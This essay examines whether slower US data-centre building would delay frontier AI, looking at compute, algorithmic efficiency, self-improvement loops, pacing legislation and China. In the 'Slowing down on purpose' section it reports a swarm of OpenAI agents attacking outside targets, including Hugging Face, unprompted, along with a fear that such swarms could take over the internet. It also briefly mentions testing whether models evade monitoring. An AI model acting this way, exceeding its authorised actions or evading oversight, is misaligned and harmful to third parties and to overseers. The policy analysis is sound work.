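Redwood thinks AI will raise US productivity by about 1 percent a year for several years. The 0.3 percent of GDP that the country might lose from weaker investment would then equal less than four months of AI's benefits. If companies used the extra time well enough to raise the annual gain from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, they would make up the lost output in three years. If scarce or expensive compute instead delayed AI's benefits by four months, the loss would double. Redwood expects data centers to keep adding enough capacity for AI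 use to grow, which helps Rajan's case.

Not all of these losses should count against Rajan's case for a slowdown. If AI revenue can't support the current level of investment, spending and share prices will fall anyway, and stopping earlier could save money that would otherwise go into unwanted chips. The same applies to some of the losses of neoclouds and their lenders, who also accepted the risk in exchange for a return.

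The losses of people who made no such bet are harder to dismiss. A Taiwanese factory worker or a Texas electrician could lose a year's income in a slowdown that gives a Chicago bank more time to fix its chatbot. The bank's customers gain nothing they could use to compensate either worker. Americans with mortgages or high electricity bills may benefit, but Taiwan gets very little in return.

The cause of the slowdown matters more than any of these adjustments. The permit delays in the mildest forecasts would cost the United States about 0.05 percent of GDP, which AI could make up in less than three weeks at Redwood's rate. Rajan's breather could easily be worth that loss. In Bloomberg's crash scenario, the country would lose nearly a year's growth, or about two years of AI's gains, and no plausible improvement in how companies adopt AI would make up for it soon.

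## Do fewer data centers slow the race for stronger AI?

Building fewer data centers would slow the leading AI labs less than one might expect, because they can train a very strong model on a small part of the compute they already have. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. If an AI chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 100,000 chips could finish such a run in 12 days. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would need 200 megawatts. US developers had more than 280 times that much capacity under construction in early November.

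But labs also need compute before the final training run, to test ideas before they build a model around them. A shortage could hurt labs more during this testing than during the final run.

### Why being first might matter

The race that Rajan describes makes most sense if each better model helps produce the next one sooner. Without that feedback loop, a lab three months ahead of its rival stays about 1.4 times as capable if both double their capability every six months.

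Suppose instead that the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before. The second takes 4.8 months, the third takes 3.8, and all the later ones fit within 30 months of the start. After two years the leader's model is 3.5 times as capable as its rival's, and after 29 months it is 74 times as capable, although the rival is still only three months behind. (At 30 months the arithmetic gives an infinitely capable model, so something else would have to slow the leader first.)

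Now suppose research gets harder as labs use up the easy ideas, and each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last. Over the same two years, the leader's advantage shrinks from 1.4 times to 1.2 times. So the case for racing depends on whether AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it is getting better at building its successors. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, was able to look inside the company. It estimates that AI accounts for 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research, according to Tadepalli (2026) in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli puts AI's share at less than half, because Anthropic would also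 have bought more compute for its faster researchers to use.

Outsiders can't easily settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Researchers at both organizations are very uncertain how to interpret that evidence.

A lab that is unsure about the loop may still spend more on compute than its customers will pay for. Suppose $20 billion of extra compute raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points, and winning is worth $1 trillion. The extra chance is worth $50 billion, so the lab gains by buying the compute even if no customer uses it. If four equally matched labs all do this, each still has one chance in four, and together they have spent $80 billion. If the prize were only $100 billion, the extra chance would be worth $5 billion and none of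 them would buy the compute.

The labs expect very large rewards. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September and claimed a potential market of $30 trillion. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of this money pays for serving customers, so the totals overstate what the labs spend on the race.

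There are good reasons to doubt that a lead would last. Rajan's reason is that employees take secrets with them when they change jobs. Anthropic evidently worries about secrets too, since it told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." If a frontier model takes only 12 days to train on one campus, a rival that learns how to train it can catch up quickly. The leader may also be unable to test ideas as fast as its AI produces them, and then its doubling times would stop getting shorter. That limit comes from compute, so it matters a lot whether data center building slows.

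### Better algorithms and more chips

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in AI capabilities, though he still considers compute a key resource for research. An algorithmic improvement lets a lab get the same result with fewer operations, or a better result with the same number.

His evidence includes several models that were nearly equal after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text about equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored lower, 137 to 149. The differences in score came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and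 training rewards successful attempts.

Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, so these scores alone don't show that labs can manage with fewer chips. The figure of 10^26 operations is better evidence because it covers both stages, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One commenter there points out that Anthropic's claim is about "most" of its models. The strongest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

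Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. To see what slower building does, it helps to combine this with the growth in chips:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If physical compute grows threefold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, effective compute grows 18-fold a year. A thousandfold gain then takes ln(1,000) / ln(18), or about 2.4 years. If physical compute doubles each year instead, effective compute grows 12-fold and the same gain takes about 2.8 years, a delay of less than five months.

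The sixfold estimate could be too high. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the best public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved 44-fold in six years, or a little less than twofold a year. Their largest runs used only a ten-millionth of 10^26 operations, and they left out reinforcement learning and the labs' secret methods. Progress at the labs is therefore probably faster, but twofold a year is a useful low estimate.

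| Yearly growth in physical compute | Time to a thousandfold gain if algorithms improve sixfold a year | Time if they improve twofold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Twofold | 2.8 years | 5.0 years |
| None | 3.9 years | 10.0 years |

The slower algorithms improve, the more a data center slowdown delays stronger AI. But even in the top right of the table, where chips matter more, a lab that doubles its compute instead of tripling it is delayed by a little over a year.

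All of these figures assume that algorithmic progress does not itself slow down when labs have less compute. It probably would. Tadepalli uses a simple equation to describe how research depends on both:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI multiplies a lab's research labor (human and AI combined) by 10 and its compute stays the same, progress speeds up only about 3.5 times, because researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas. That figure comes from an equation with assumed exponents, but Tadepalli thinks the main conclusion doesn't depend on this exact equation.

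After one year, the lab whose compute doubles annually instead of tripling has two-thirds as much as it would have had, so by this equation its algorithms improve 17 percent more slowly. After two years they improve 31 percent more slowly. The thousandfold gain then takes about 3.4 years instead of 2.8, and the total delay grows from five months to a year.

Some algorithmic improvements also deliver most of their benefit only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves a tenth of the effort in a small run but three-quarters in a run 100,000 times larger. A lab limited to small runs would miss most of that benefit. But Davidson thinks the effect on AI self-improvement is probably small, given how labs seem to measure their progress.

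People who worry about AI would greatly value a year's delay, but getting one would take a much bigger slowdown than anyone forecasts. A lab that doubles its compute twice ends up with 56 percent less than one that triples it twice. The same equation gives a delay of about two weeks if labs have 4 percent less compute than planned throughout, and four and a half months if they have 30 percent less.

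The delay could also be smaller than this, because labs can adapt. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger. A lab that can't get more chips has a stronger reason to use its AI to find ways to get more out of the chips it has.

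### Would labs cut research or customers?

If a lab has less compute than it planned, what it cuts determines whether the slowdown improves safety or only delays adoption. Labs rarely publish how they divide their compute, but *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) uses an illustrative split in which 66 percent goes to capabilities research. Suppose the other 34 percent goes to customers, and the lab loses 10 percent of its total compute.

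| What the lab cuts | Compute for research | Compute for customers | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only customers | unchanged | 29% less | unchanged |
| Both equally | 10% less | 10% less | 5% slower |
| Only research | 15% less | unchanged | 7% slower |

If the lab protects its research, customers lose nearly a third of their compute and stronger AI arrives just as soon. This is the worst outcome for Rajan, because the companies he wants to help absorb the entire cut. If the lab protects its customers instead, they lose no compute, but research slows by only 7 percent.

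A lab that believes in the race will want to protect its research from a computing shortage. But customers pay for much of the next data center, and a lab that turns them away may struggle to fund its research later. After a stock market listing, shareholders would also push the lab to keep serving customers, particularly at a company like Anthropic, which by September had managed only two profitable quarters in a row. Raising prices is an obvious compromise, since it brings in more money per chip without taking chips from research. Ordinary companies would then be more likely to feel the shortage before researchers did.

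The leading labs may also avoid most of the shortage by outbidding everyone else for data centers that are already running. Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. If so, scarcity would mostly hurt smaller labs and start-ups, leaving fewer competitors without slowing the leading labs much.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee it. Regular figures from several labs would show which of these choices the labs were making.

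### Slowing down on purpose

Many people at the labs also want to be able to slow AI development, but in a way they can direct and control. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Kaplan, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They wanted the option to slow down, rather than an immediate slowdown, because each company and country is under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

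Amodei went further in September, writing that labs must improve their models more slowly. He was alarmed by AI's growing role in research and by the incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

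His plan has three steps. Labs would first give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

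Rajan's critics could ask what companies would do with the extra time, and Amodei asks the same question about AI safety. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the day were too weak to show the dangers researchers needed to study, but current models do show them. He believes an extra year or two spent on making AI systems reliably do what people intend could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

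In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. The speed limit would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

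A wait like this interrupts the feedback loop directly. In the earlier example, where each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the last, ten doublings take 27 months. If every doubling requires a new model and the lab has to wait 90 days before using each one for research, they take about 54 months. Without the wait, the tenth doubling would take less than four weeks, so the wait matters most when progress is fastest. This calculation somewhat exaggerates the effect, since researchers would keep working with the previous model in the meantime. A shortage of data centers doesn't impose a fixed wait like this on each new model.

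Limits on research compute would be closer to a data center slowdown but much better targeted. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, pacing cuts the share of compute that goes to capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent, and customers get 51 percent. If total compute stayed the same, research would get 70 percent less, which would slow algorithmic progress by 42 percent according to Tadepalli's equation. A building slowdown would have to cut total compute by 70 percent to reduce research compute as much, assuming labs divided their compute as before, and customers would also get 70 percent less.

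This version would serve Rajan's aims better than the slowdown he welcomed, because companies would have more time to get used to each generation of models and more compute to run them on.

A limit on capabilities research would be hard to enforce because someone has to decide which work counts, and labs would have a strong incentive to relabel it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would exempt safety work and customer access but count doubtful cases as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen think thorough audits could keep the error in the reported split between capabilities and other work to about 6 percent, even if labs tried to cheat.

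The labs also disagree about what to measure. In November Pachocki proposed limits on how well a model predicts text after pretraining, which labs would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. It could also push labs toward smaller pretrained models and heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. He would test finished models, test whether they can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up research.

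*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already slowed down on its own, delaying pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November because of concerns about self-improvement. That delay applies to only one lab, but it is longer than the two weeks that a 4 percent shortage of compute might cause.

### Is pacing regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The charge is plausible because audits and embedded evaluators cost a large lab a tiny share of its budget but could be a serious burden for a start-up. A limit on the speed of progress also protects whoever is ahead if it stops rivals from catching up.

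Other details of Anthropic's proposals fit the charge less well. If a lab has to wait 90 days after each new model, its rivals get 90 days to close the gap, so the leader could lose more than anyone. McCandlish wants regulation to cover large developers' models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold Anthropic previously supported. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Whether pacing helps the leader will depend on the exact rules, and a plan that applied only to large developers would be much less open to Sacks's objection.

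Sacks doesn't object to labs slowing down on their own. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told them to do so without asking for anything in return, and that he preferred product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes, to government approval. He also thought fear of AI was "becoming a panic," according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

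With liability, the government doesn't have to guess which models are dangerous, which is an advantage. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent the very large disasters that worry Amodei. Liability also doesn't solve the employees' problem, since a lab that slows down alone can still lose to one that doesn't. Amodei acknowledges that some agreements between labs may be illegal without the government's help, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel.

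Karpf distrusts Amodei's plan for nearly the opposite reason. He agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, especially under rules proposed by the head of the company that is winning. Although Sacks wants less government control and Karpf wants more, both have noticed that Anthropic has a lot of money at stake. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day in early December. Their agreement doesn't answer either critic, because established companies can share an interest in keeping others out.

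### What about China?

The most common objection to any American slowdown is that China wouldn't join it. Amodei opposes a halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it seeks an agreement with China on safety.

The United States has a large lead in data centers. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has only about 7 percent as much computing capacity as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Epoch AI's earlier research found that Huawei should improve substantially by 2030 but that export controls limit its most important ways of catching up.

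The gap between two countries also depends on how many data centers each has and who can use them, so it can't be measured by comparing two buildings. As a rough guide, suppose a Chinese lab had 7 percent as much compute as an American one and equally good algorithms. At the 18-fold yearly growth in the earlier example, it would be about 11 months behind. If American labs had 4 percent less compute than planned, their lead would shrink by about two weeks. A slowdown of the size most analysts forecast therefore doesn't threaten the lead. A much larger one could, particularly because American builders are running short of permits and grid connections while Chinese builders mainly lack chips. A long freeze on construction in Texas would give Huawei time to make more chips.

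The importance of algorithms also makes the lead harder to protect. If 10^26 operations are enough to train a frontier model, a country with far fewer data centers can train one as soon as it learns the methods. One leaked technique could then reduce an American company's lead more than a year of construction delays would.

An agreement with China also becomes harder to verify as frontier models need less compute, because inspectors would have to watch more sites. BackslashN points out that many proposed treaties rely on watching the largest groups of chips, assuming that smaller ones can't produce dangerous models. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but neither country can use it to check how fast the other is training its next model.
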